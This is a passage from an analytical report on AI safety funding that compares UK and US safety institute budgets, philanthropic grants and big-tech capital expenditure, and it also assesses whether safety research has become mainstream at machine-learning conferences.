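The same Budget gave about as much to Sovereign AI, the government's unit for building up British AI companies, as to the institute. The Treasury's announcement lists £60 million for the unit's investment fund and £60 million for a scheme that buys research and development from companies, which together equal the institute's £120 million. TechUK, writing after the Budget, lists £80 million for the buying scheme, bringing the total to £140 million, a sixth more than the institute received. The overall package had also grown, from over £600 million to over £700 million, so the government may have added money on Budget day.

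On either figure, new money for testing AI's risks roughly matched new money for this one effort to promote the industry. But the investment fund takes stakes in companies, so the government could get some of its money back or even make a profit. The buying scheme covers AI security and assurance as well as health care, so part of it may pay for safety work. The comparison also leaves out the money each body already had.

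### The American center

Congress allowed the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) up to $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. The British institute's £66 million is worth about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, or more than eight times as much.

| Fiscal year | Amount for CAISI | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | Appropriation |
| 2025 | Up to $10 million | Appropriation, carried over from 2024 |
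| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriation |
| 2027 | $28.0 million | Request |
| 2027–2032 | $20 million a year | Authorisation, not yet law |

"Up to" sets a maximum, so NIST could have spent less. The 2026 wording, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, also requires NIST to spend at least $55 million on its AI research and measurement as a whole. It is unclear from the quotation whether that $55 million includes CAISI's $10 million. Adding the two to get $65 million may count CAISI twice, and using the $55 million alone would include much NIST research that has little to do with safety.

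Slides by Gates and Szakal, who work on NIST's budget and policy, show CAISI's budget growing from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in 2027, but give no source for the $11.0 million. That figure is NIST's own estimate of the budget from which its plan starts, whereas the $10 million baseline is a limit Congress set on money to expand NIST's AI work through CAISI.

NIST may have reached the higher figure of $11.0 million by assigning CAISI some of its general AI money or allowing for higher pay. It also notified Congress of a reorganisation in April 2026, which would have raised the baseline if it moved a few posts into CAISI. A series should use the same baseline throughout, because the rise to $28.0 million is 155% from $11.0 million but 180% from $10 million.

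### Following CAISI's money for 2027

The $28.0 million is still only a request, which NIST made as part of a plan to shrink the agency. These are the agency's figures from Gates and Szakal, in millions of dollars. Earmarks are funds that members of Congress direct to specific local projects.

| | 2025, enacted | 2026, enacted | 2027, request | 2027, House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |
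| NIST, without earmarks | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |
| NIST's laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion in 2026, 60% more than the year before, but earmarks account for almost all of the increase. Funding for NIST's laboratory programmes fell slightly, and the limit for CAISI didn't change. The larger total therefore doesn't show that NIST's AI work grew.

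The 2027 request would raise CAISI's share of the laboratory budget from 1.3% to 3.8% while shrinking that budget. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), the House bill, would give NIST far more than the request overall but slightly less for its laboratories. Laboratory funding would fall $118.5 million from its 2026 level, so NIST could provide CAISI's extra $17 million only by cutting other research further.

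A separate bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would give CAISI a basis in law. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 in June.

The bill could therefore become law without CAISI receiving any extra money. It would authorise $120 million over six years, but appropriators would decide how much to provide each year and could choose less. The $20 million a year is also below the administration's own request for 2027. Obernolte thinks CAISI needs about $100 million. If he means each year, that is five times what his bill would authorise and ten times the current limit.

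The unanimous vote is good evidence that both parties want the center to exist, but weaker evidence that they want to pay for it, because authorising money takes nothing away from other programmes. Draft legislation on CAISI from the House Science Committee (2026) also provides for a possible study of how much funding the center should have and whether it should become a separate agency, so Congress may not have decided how large it should be.

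The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own 2027 bill for commerce, justice and science on 12 November 2026. The bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no figure for CAISI. Congress put CAISI's 2026 limit in the explanatory statement, which sets out how agencies should divide their money. The 2027 equivalent, *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, opens with general support for AI research at NIST, but only a specific instruction in its NIST section would show what senators intend for CAISI.

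That instruction would not be final either, since the House and Senate must agree on one bill. Congress had passed none of its regular 2027 spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October. A stopgap law keeps military construction programmes going until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). If the same terms apply to NIST, CAISI can spend about $10 million a year, or roughly $2 million over those ten weeks. *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Congress may need another stopgap after that.

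As of mid-November, Congress had not approved any of the proposed increase for CAISI, so the right entry for 2027 was a blank with a note beside it. Entering $28.0 million would have shown the center nearly tripling in size.

### Institutes in other countries

Other governments have mostly announced one-off totals when setting up an institute. The table gives those founding amounts in local currency, not current yearly budgets.

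| Institute | Founding amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years | C$10 million |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$50 million, for the centre it grew out of | Multi-year | – |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | Multi-year | – |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Start-up money | – |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Part of a larger agency's budget | – | – |
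| South Korean AI Safety Institute | Part of a larger institute's budget | – | – |

As with multi-year grants, entering Canada's whole C$50 million under a single year would overstate that year's funding fivefold.

Singapore's figure needs a different correction. The government put S$50 million into the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022, when the centre's work included privacy technology. The government did not name it the country's AI safety institute until 2024. Counting all the money as safety funding from 2022 would date the new commitment two years too early, but leaving it out would suggest that the institute has no funding.

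The EU AI Office is mainly a regulator. Its staff help enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and promote the use of AI in Europe. Some staff test models or commission research into risks, but much of the budget pays for legal and administrative work. A ranking of safety institutes by budget would place the office well above Canada's institute, but it would not show that the office does more research.

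Japan placed its AI safety institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and South Korea placed its own inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Both hosts are existing public bodies that may pay for offices, computers and some of the staff. Counting a host's whole budget would greatly overstate spending on safety, while entering zero would understate it. A tally of government funding should list both countries as funders but leave their institutes out of the total until the hosts publish separate figures for them.

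### Research programmes outside the institutes

Governments also fund safety research at universities and companies through programmes outside safety institutes' budgets. The clearest US example is NSF's programme on safe learning-enabled systems. McAleese put its 2024 funding at $10.0 million, equal to CAISI's maximum for the year. Open Philanthropy supplied part of that money, so an analyst should subtract its contribution to get the public total.

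Even $10 million is only about 0.1% of NSF's yearly budget of roughly $9 billion. But that figure excludes safety research that NSF funds through its ordinary computer-science grants, where projects on robustness or explainability compete with proposals on other topics. Those grants would be better evidence that safety research has become mainstream than a special programme would be. NSF publishes a summary of each award, so analysts could classify the summaries much as they classify paper abstracts, with the same problems of definition and error. They would also need to divide each multi-year award across the years it covers.

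In the UK, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, a programme with £59 million over several years to look for ways of giving mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. The AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which has £27 million for outside researchers.

The second figure mixes public and private money. It includes contributions from OpenAI and other partners, and OpenAI's $7.5 million already appears among company contributions to philanthropy. It probably also overlaps with the more than £15 million in grants that the AI Security Institute mentions on its website. Adding the institute's £66 million to £59 million and £27 million would give £152 million, which isn't Britain's annual spending on safety. The £66 million is yearly, but the other two amounts cover several years, and the £27 million may include part of the £66 million.

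A usable British total would exclude private money and be corrected for timing and double counting, as the philanthropic totals need to be. ARIA and the institute could easily supply the missing figures for yearly payments, since both must track these payments for their accounts.

### New names and new remits

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new body in its title as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". MeriTalk reports that the body's name and mission statement changed, but its maximum funding stayed at $10 million. H.R. 9363 would rename it again.

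A search of budget documents for "AI safety institute" would find the American and British bodies until 2025 but miss them after they were renamed that year, wrongly suggesting that both governments had abandoned the subject. A search for "AI security" would overcount British spending, because it would also pick up the cyber-defence and biosecurity money in the October Budget. An analyst can avoid both errors by tracking each organisation through its changes of name.

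Changes in what an organisation does are harder to correct for. The British institute still lists alignment and control among its research areas. CAISI's plan for 2027 includes both promoting American AI and testing for dangerous abilities, and Gates and Szakal don't report how much of the $28.0 million is for each. The next table shows one interpretation of which tasks count as safety research.

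| Institute | Work | Safety research? |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Alignment, control and the risk of AI systems acting on their own | Yes, even on a narrow definition |
| UK | Testing how far AI helps with cyberattacks, and how well safeguards hold | Yes, as work on dangerous capabilities |
| UK | AI's influence on people's views, and society's resilience | Partly, depending on the definition |
| UK | Advising the British and allied governments | No, though the advice draws on research |
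| US | Testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats | Yes, as work on dangerous capabilities |
| US | Analysing leading Chinese models and vulnerabilities | Partly, since some of it serves economic competition |
| US | Assessing the state of AI progress | Mostly not |
| US | Speeding up AI innovation and the adoption of American AI | No |

An institute's whole budget isn't comparable with the papers, grants and researchers counted so far, because those measure research and the budget also pays for managers, lawyers, security and offices. Work outside the research category can still reduce risk. For example, helping a minister understand a test result may do more for public safety than publishing another paper about the test.

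When an institute's remit changes, its total budget can be a poor guide to its spending on safety research. Suppose an institute spends 60% of a £66 million budget on safety research. Its budget then rises to £106 million, but ministers give it new duties and the research share falls to 40%. The 60% and 40% shares are invented, since neither institute publishes such a split. The budget has grown 61%, but safety research funding has grown only 7%, from £39.6 million to £42.4 million.

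The institutes could remove much of this uncertainty by reporting their spending under a few fixed headings, such as research, testing, policy advice and administration. Until they do, outsiders can at best estimate a range, from the spending on work that clearly fits a narrow definition of AI safety to the whole budget.

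## Comparing safety money with AI money

An analyst who wants to express safety grants and institute budgets as a share of AI spending has to choose what to count as AI spending. The total could be company capital expenditure, private investment, company research spending or public research budgets, and the choice can change the share by a factor of ten or more. The total is more obvious for papers, because a safety paper and any other conference paper are the same kind of thing.

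### Four possible denominators

| AI money | What it pays for | Main problem as a match for safety funding |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | Buildings, chips, power, cooling and networks | Little of it is research, and it leaves out salaries |
| Private investment | Anything an AI start-up buys, often over several years | It leaves out what established companies pay from their own revenue |
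| Company research spending | Researchers and the computing they use | Company accounts seldom separate AI from other research |
| Public research budgets | Projects at universities and public laboratories | They leave out the companies that build the largest models |

Commentators usually measure AI spending by capital expenditure because listed companies report it every quarter. They focus mostly on Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. These companies' spending covers construction, electricity supply and cooling as well as processors, according to a Turkish news report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Some of it has little to do with AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud customers run plenty of ordinary software. In the third quarter of 2026, its cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion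 in capital expenditure, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, an analyst's running tally (Fitzgerald, 2026).

Spending on data-centre construction is a poor comparison for research grants, even when the data centres are only for AI. Grants mostly pay people, who need to be paid again the next year, whereas Alphabet expects its servers to last six years and its data centres between seven and 40. Companies also build data centres to serve paying customers, so capital expenditure rises with the number of customers as well as with the effort to make AI more capable. Safety researchers at these companies use the same machines, so a small part of the AI spending is also safety spending.

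Private investment is a somewhat better match, because start-ups, like grantees, usually raise money to spend over several years. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page last updated in December 2025, puts venture funding for AI start-ups at $131.5 billion in 2024. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million that year, or 0.13% as much. But start-ups rent much of their computing from the four large companies, so adding investment to capital expenditure counts some money twice. Investment in Anthropic also counts entirely as AI money, although part of it pays for one of the larger safety teams.

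Company spending on AI research would be the best figure to compare with safety funding, but outsiders can't isolate it. Listed companies typically report one research and development total for the whole business, which for these four includes work on shopping, advertising and office software. That total also includes spending on their safety teams, so an analyst who uses it should count that spending as safety money too.

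*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives an American example of public funding. NSF spends about $1 billion a year on computer science research. Excluding $5 million from Open Philanthropy, NSF's safety programme offered an average of $7.5 million a year in 2023 and 2024, or 0.75% of that budget. It would be a larger share of NSF's spending on AI research alone.

A political target for AI spending can be mistaken for a budget. The Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024) urged Congress to reach at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI, and asked for emergency money to close the gap between current spending and that target. The same $7.5 million is 0.02% of the target, about 32 times smaller than its share of NSF's actual computer science budget.

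### One funder against four companies

One advantage of capital expenditure is that the figures are recent and fairly consistent from year to year. The table compares it with Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building.

| Year | Coefficient Giving's commitments | Four companies' capital expenditure | Ratio | Capital expenditure per safety dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
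| 2024 | $168 million | About $250 billion | 0.07% | $1,490 |
| 2025 | $351 million | About $410 billion | 0.09% | $1,170 |
| 2026, expected | About $1 billion | $720–740 billion | 0.14% | $730 |

The 2024 figure for the companies is an inference. Fitzgerald reports that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that this was 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which implies about $250 billion. The 2025 figure comes from a Financial Times count. The 2026 range reflects the companies' own plans at the end of October, and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range.

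The ratio roughly doubled in two years, because Coefficient Giving's commitments grew about sixfold while the companies' spending grew about threefold. Revisions to the companies' plans hardly change this result. In January they expected to spend a little over $640 billion, which would have made the 2026 ratio 0.16%. By spring they planned to spend about $725 billion, which lowered the ratio to 0.14%, and it has stayed there since.

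Over the same period, the gap in dollars grew by about $160 billion in 2025 and is on course to grow by almost $320 billion in 2026. The gap is a poor measure of safety funding, because when one side spends 730 times as much as the other, it will widen in almost any year that the larger side expands, even if the smaller side triples. To keep it from widening in 2026, Coefficient Giving would have to commit more than $300 billion, which is far more than any foundation owns.

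The 2026 ratio depends on a forecast. If Coefficient Giving committed less than about $625 million, the ratio would be no higher than in 2025. That looks unlikely, since it committed $352 million in August alone. Keeping up may be harder in 2027, when Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars. Coefficient Giving would then need to commit about $1.4 billion.

This ratio covers one funder and excludes company and government spending on safety, so it doesn't measure safety's share of AI money. With the philanthropic totals estimated earlier, the ratio is 0.09% for 2024, 0.12% for 2025 and 0.24% for 2026. It also rises, though the 2026 figure is the least certain.

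The ratio also compares multi-year promises with purchases that last for years. Under the earlier assumption that every grant lasts three years, Coefficient Giving's grantees would spend about $506 million in 2026, and dividing that by the year's capital expenditure would halve the ratio to 0.07%. But it is only fair to spread out the equipment as well. Suppose that all four companies divide their spending as Alphabet did in the third quarter, with 65% for servers and networks and 35% for data centres, and that the data centres last 20 years. A year's use of everything they bought from 2024 to 2026 then costs about $175 billion, and the ratio is 0.3%, about twice the headline figure. (This leaves out older equipment and older grants.)

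Even differences in how AI spending is counted are large next to safety funding. The Turkish report puts the four companies' capital expenditure for the first nine months of 2026 at $496.7 billion, while Fitzgerald puts it at over $515 billion, probably because he includes equipment acquired through finance leases. The difference is about 18 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit all year. Meta will also lease two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion to build, but it owns only 20% of them, so most of that construction won't appear in its capital expenditure.

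### The claim of 10,000 to 1

*Safety Research & Resources* attributes a much starker ratio to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He reportedly claimed that investment in capabilities (making AI more powerful) exceeds investment in safety by 10,000 to 1, but the page gives no date or occasion. The next line compares the more than $100 billion that companies spend on building artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks) with about $10 million of public-sector safety research. Dividing $100 billion by $10 million gives 10,000, so the ratio probably comes from these amounts.

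If so, the claim compares private spending on AI with only public spending on safety. It leaves out foundations and companies, which pay for most safety work. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a Senate subcommittee that July, called the NSF programme small and said that foundations and private individuals funded most AI safety research. *Safety Research & Resources* itself estimates total safety funding at $250 million to $400 million a year, and $100 billion is 250 to 400 times that amount.

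The ratio could have come from figures like those in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), written for a Senate forum that December, although the statement does not contain the ratio itself. Russell cited the investor Ian Hogarth's estimate that eight organisations had raised $20 billion to develop AGI in the first three months of 2023, about ten times NSF's entire budget for those months. At that pace they would raise $80 billion in a year, 8,000 times the NSF safety programme's $10 million.

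Dividing the $20 billion by the $10 million gives a ratio of 2,000 to 1. Shortform's *#1079*, a summary of a 2026 podcast with the technology critic Tristan Harris, attributes the same ratio to Russell, saying that $2,000 goes to making AI more powerful for every dollar that goes to making it safe. The match could be a coincidence. Russell may have given either ratio in a talk or an interview, but the date and wording remain unconfirmed until someone finds the original.

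The claim can still be tested with current figures.

| AI money | Safety money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion, company spending on AGI | $10 million, public research | 10,000 to 1 |
| $250 billion, capital expenditure in 2024 | $236 million, philanthropy | 1,060 to 1 |
| $410 billion, capital expenditure in 2025 | $505 million, philanthropy | 810 to 1 |
| $730 billion, capital expenditure planned for 2026 | $1.78 billion, expected philanthropy | 410 to 1 |
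| $730 billion, capital expenditure planned for 2026 | $96 million, British and American safety institutes | 7,600 to 1 |

The ratio of 10,000 to 1 is still about right for public money, but it is more than 20 times too high for all safety spending. At that ratio, the whole world would spend only $73 million on safety in 2026, about a fifth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August. Excluding buildings from capabilities spending would lower the ratio further.

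These ratios don't form a trend, because they seem to measure different things. A 2017 forum answer in *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend* put funding for AI research at something like 100 times funding for AI safety research. The later ratios of 2,000 and 10,000 seem to include everything that companies spend or raise, so comparing them with the 2017 figure doesn't show that safety's position has become a hundred times worse. In the one consistent series available, which compares capital expenditure with philanthropy, the ratio has fallen since 2024.

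*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) arrives at a number of similar size by estimating how much safety is worth, which doesn't depend on how much companies spend on data centres. It takes global safety spending in 2024 to be just over $100 million and uses an economic model by Charles Jones to argue that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. That would be $300 billion to $1.5 trillion, which ranges roughly from the four companies' capital expenditure in 2024 to twice their plans for 2026.

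### What companies spend on safety

All of these ratios leave out safety work inside AI companies. McAleese's estimate of $32 million a year for that work dates from around 2023, when by his count Anthropic had 164 employees. The table gives his figures for each company.

| Company | Safety staff | Typical salary | Cost per person | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
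| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

He doubled salaries to allow for other costs, based on the tax returns of two nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did mostly theoretical work, and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, which runs experiments on models. Two is a reasonable compromise for a nonprofit. For a company that trains the largest models it is probably too low, and McAleese says the estimate is likely to be conservative because companies such as OpenAI spend far more on computing. (The Anthropic row doesn't follow his own rule either, since twice $360,000 is $720,000.)

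The $32 million figure is now out of date. At $600,000 per person, the 90 technical safety staff that McAleese counted at four companies in 2025 would cost $54 million a year. The 373 people in Olson's broader count for Bloomberg would cost $224 million. Both figures would be higher if pay has risen since 2023, as it probably has.

Spending on computing is the larger unknown. According to *Safety Research & Resources*, most AI companies don't publish how they divide their budgets between safety and capabilities. The only percentage it lists is for IBM, a rise from 2.9% to 4.6% of AI budgets between 2022 and 2024, and it doesn't explain what the money paid for. Applying 4.6% to a company like Google would give a huge sum with almost no evidence to support it.

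Even a much smaller percentage would change the total substantially. Alphabet plans capital expenditure of about $200 billion in 2026. If 65% of that goes to servers and networking equipment, as it did in the third quarter, they will account for about $130 billion. The percentages in the next table are invented.

| Share of Alphabet's new servers used for safety research | Purchase price | Compared with all expected philanthropy in 2026 |
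|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $130 million | 7% |
| 1% | $1.3 billion | 73% |
| 2% | $2.6 billion | 146% |

If safety work used more than about 1.4% of this one company's equipment, that equipment would cost more than all the safety grants foundations expect to make in 2026. The true share may well be lower, because most of these machines serve customers. The servers would also last six years, so the yearly cost would be a sixth of the price shown. Still, an analyst choosing between 0.1% and 1% without evidence would change the total by more than twice what all philanthropists gave to safety in 2025.

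The same uncertainty affects the trend. If Alphabet's safety teams got 1% of its new servers one year and 0.5% the next, with total purchases unchanged, safety research would get $650 million less new equipment, but the ratio of grants to capital expenditure would stay the same.

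## Judging whether the growth amounts to mainstreaming

Safety's share of papers at the largest machine-learning conferences has clearly risen, but mainstreaming also requires that a growing share of the people and money come from outside the dedicated safety organisations. The papers contain clues about both, because authors list their employers on the first page and usually thank their funders at the end.

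### Who does the work

The conference tracker's makers searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for links to the AI safety community. They compiled a list of organisations, training programmes and funders, then looked for those names in each paper's opening page and acknowledgements. A language model checked every match to separate affiliations and thanks from passing mentions.

Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link, compared with 150 of the 954 from 2026 that could be checked. The last two rows below apply the 2026 percentages to all 999 safety papers from that year.

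| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers checked | 9 | 954 |
| Linked to a listed organisation or funder | 5 (56%) | 150 (16%) |
| No link found | 4 (44%) | 804 (84%) |
| Linked papers as a share of all accepted papers | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Other safety papers as a share of all accepted papers | 0.1% | 7.0% |

On these figures, the growth meets both conditions for mainstreaming. Safety papers with no link to the listed organisations rose from almost none to 7% of accepted conference papers, and the listed organisations also increased their output.

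Nine papers are a weak baseline, however. If five of nine have a link, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 21% to 86%, so 56% is not a reliable estimate of the normal level for the early field. Still, chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall, since a true rate of 16% would produce five or more linked papers out of nine less than 1% of the time.

The tracker's totals provide a larger baseline. About 600 papers from all years have a link. Excluding 2026 leaves roughly 450 of 1,330, or about a third, which would mean the linked share halved in 2026. But the makers describe the decline as slight, so the total and the yearly figures may follow different rules. Checking their published data would resolve this.

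The 16% is also a lower bound. The search covers only listed organisations, first-page affiliations and the first block of acknowledgements, so it can miss a mentor thanked in an appendix. The makers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. Linked papers would make up half of the 2026 total only if the search had missed more than two-thirds of them.

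The list creates a bias in the other direction. It includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose authors appear on 107, 74 and 51 papers, but these companies count as part of the wider field here. The list also counts Mila, a large AI research institute in Montreal, as a safety organisation, although it works on much else. Moving these papers to the wider field would make the dedicated organisations' share even smaller.

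A better reason to doubt the result is that people can carry a movement's ideas into jobs that have no visible connection with it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job at a technology company and reads safety papers on the community's forums in her spare time. If she later published a safety paper, the search might find no link to the movement.

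To estimate how common such authors are, someone could pick 100 unlinked papers at random and check whether their lead authors had attended a safety fellowship, course or student group. The tracker's result would hold if only ten had, but if 60 had, most of the apparent outsiders would be graduates of the dedicated organisations.

### Who pays

Authors thank Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, in 120 of the safety papers. The next most common philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with ten papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with eight. Open Philanthropy also dominates the grant totals.

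In other respects, philanthropy shows little sign of mainstreaming. Most of the large donors have been in the field for years. Good Ventures dates from 2011, Longview from 2018, and Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund from 2019. The OpenAI Foundation is the main newcomer. Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026, plans to give about $20 million in its first round, but its initial money comes from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and other existing backers.

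Critics argue that this money has manufactured the field's visibility. The Anchorage Daily News article *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) reports that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a talent pipeline of think tanks, prizes, scholarships and YouTube channels. One fellowship offered student leaders up to $80,000 a year. At Stanford, more than $1.5 million went to an initiative that supports student research, hosts an annual conference and sponsors one of dozens of campus AI safety clubs. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, likewise says that funders' spending reflects the belief that superintelligence is an urgent threat. It puts Open Philanthropy's support for alignment-focused research at $336 million.

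The acknowledgements give this argument only limited support. The 120 papers are about 5% of those the tracker's makers checked. The true figure is higher, because Open Philanthropy also pays some researchers indirectly, through organisations they thank instead. But even if it had funded every linked paper, those would make up about a quarter of the total and 16% of the papers from 2026.

The timing of funding doesn't easily explain the growth either. Combined giving by three of the field's main funders barely changed between 2023 and 2024, yet the number of safety papers at the conferences more than tripled. Open Philanthropy's large increase came in 2025, too late to have paid for most of that year's papers.

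Earlier grants could still have helped draw people into the field. A student who chose her thesis topic after a club meeting has no reason to acknowledge the foundation that funded the meeting. Money spent on prizes, forums and career advice can also change what many people work on without appearing in their papers, so a low count of acknowledgements can't rule out such influence. The acknowledgements do show that most authors now get their salaries and computers from other sources.

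Some of that money comes from AI companies, which have interests of their own. Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue in *Introduction for the special issue of “Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power”* that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science papers. Company research is also cited more often. In the generative AI papers that Strauss and colleagues collected, company papers average about 78 citations and university papers about 22, after they divide the credit for joint papers.

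DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together have authors on at most a tenth of the tracker's safety papers. About three-quarters of the papers have no link to those companies or to any other listed organisation. Universities, national science agencies and other companies presumably fund most of these, but the tracker doesn't record funding for them. Adding the main public science agencies to the search list would show whether governments now regularly fund safety research through their ordinary grants. Such funding would be stronger evidence of acceptance than another philanthropic programme.

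### New work or new labels

Some of the growth may come from researchers changing how they describe their work. Someone who studied "robust classification" in 2019 can run much the same experiments in 2026 and write about "safe and trustworthy AI". Someone who trains chatbots to follow instructions can call the work alignment. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since the work may well be relevant to safety.

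The field's boundaries are unclear. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, begin with a simple definition that counts any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research. They argue that this conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about the field. If insiders don't consistently apply one definition, an author can easily move a paper into or out of the field by rewriting its abstract.

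Surveys have the same problem. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of the machine-learning researchers surveyed wanted the field to prioritize safety more, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. But the newer survey described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. The paper warns that the different definitions may explain the change.

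Counting papers on a fixed topic could show how much of the growth comes from more research and how much from wider use of the safety label. The analyst chooses a topic that existed throughout the period, such as adversarial examples, and defines it by what researchers do, whatever they call it. She then counts all the papers on it each year and notes how many use safety vocabulary. The growth factor for papers using that vocabulary is the growth factor for all papers on the topic multiplied by the growth factor for the share that use it.

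The topic figures in this example are invented, but the conference totals are close to the real ones.

| | 2019 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 2,700 | 12,000 | × 4.4 |
| Papers on the topic | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Fraction that use safety vocabulary | 10% | 60% | × 6 |
| Papers that a search for the label would find | 20 | 180 | × 9 |
| The topic's share of all papers | 7.4% | 2.5% | ÷ 3 |

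A search for the label would show ninefold growth, although the topic lost two-thirds of its place at the conferences.

The tracker is also vulnerable to relabelling because it relies on titles and abstracts, which are the parts an author would rewrite. One could measure the effect by removing words such as "safety", "aligned" and "trustworthy" from a sample of abstracts and classifying them again. If many 2026 papers dropped out of the safety class but few from 2021 did, changes in wording would explain part of the rise.

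Reference lists are less likely to change when an author merely relabels her work. An author who has changed only her vocabulary will probably keep citing the same earlier work, while one who has changed subject will start citing work on deception, oversight or dangerous capabilities. Comparing what authors cited before and after 2023 would help distinguish the two groups. Some authors will add a few fashionable citations to an introduction, so works cited in describing methods should be given more weight. The tracker's makers suggest a related study of whether papers from safety organisations cite papers by outsiders.

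Until someone runs these tests, we can only make a rough estimate of how much relabelling contributed. To explain the whole rise in safety's conference share since 2023, it would have to account for about 82% of the 2026 safety papers, which seems too high. Work on scheming, monitoring and dangerous capabilities has grown from almost nothing, and much of it had no obvious earlier equivalent because the models it tests didn't exist. But these subjects make up only about 6% of the tracker's safety papers. Interpretability, alignment training and robustness are much larger, and authors could have renamed older kinds of work in all three. Relabelling could plausibly explain a third of the rise, but nobody has the evidence to say whether it does.

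Relabelling can also reduce the count. Researchers who dislike AI safety's association with human extinction may describe the same work as reliability or security research, which a narrow classifier would not count as AI safety.

### Which concern has spread

Outsiders may have taken up safety research without sharing the worries that led the early field's founders to create it. In their review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tested this idea on older literature, mostly peer-reviewed work indexed in Scopus and Web of Science by 1 November 2023. They searched for AI terms together with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", which gave 2,666 papers, and found 117 more by following references from 11 influential papers. After screening titles and abstracts and then reading the full texts, they kept 383.

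They sorted these papers into eight groups by kind of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or corrupted inputs. The next largest dealt with lack of monitoring, and included work on models whose reasoning people can't inspect. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, contained theoretical work on machines that rewrite their own code or resist correction, and the few papers directly about existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2025) adds in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that about two-thirds of the 383 papers proposed or tested practical ways of reducing risk.

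Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, as in aviation or medicine. Their search terms favour that result. The terms include "robust", which brings in a large literature on statistical noise, but not "deception" or "loss of control", so the search misses papers that use only those terms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review excludes online forums, where much of the discussion of advanced AI takes place. The search ended in 2023, so the review describes the field just before its rapid growth at the conferences.

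The newer conference papers support a weaker version of their conclusion, because only about 14% of the tracker's safety papers cover subjects such as scheming, oversight and control. The wider field seems to have accepted the practical problems much more readily than the original argument for working on them.

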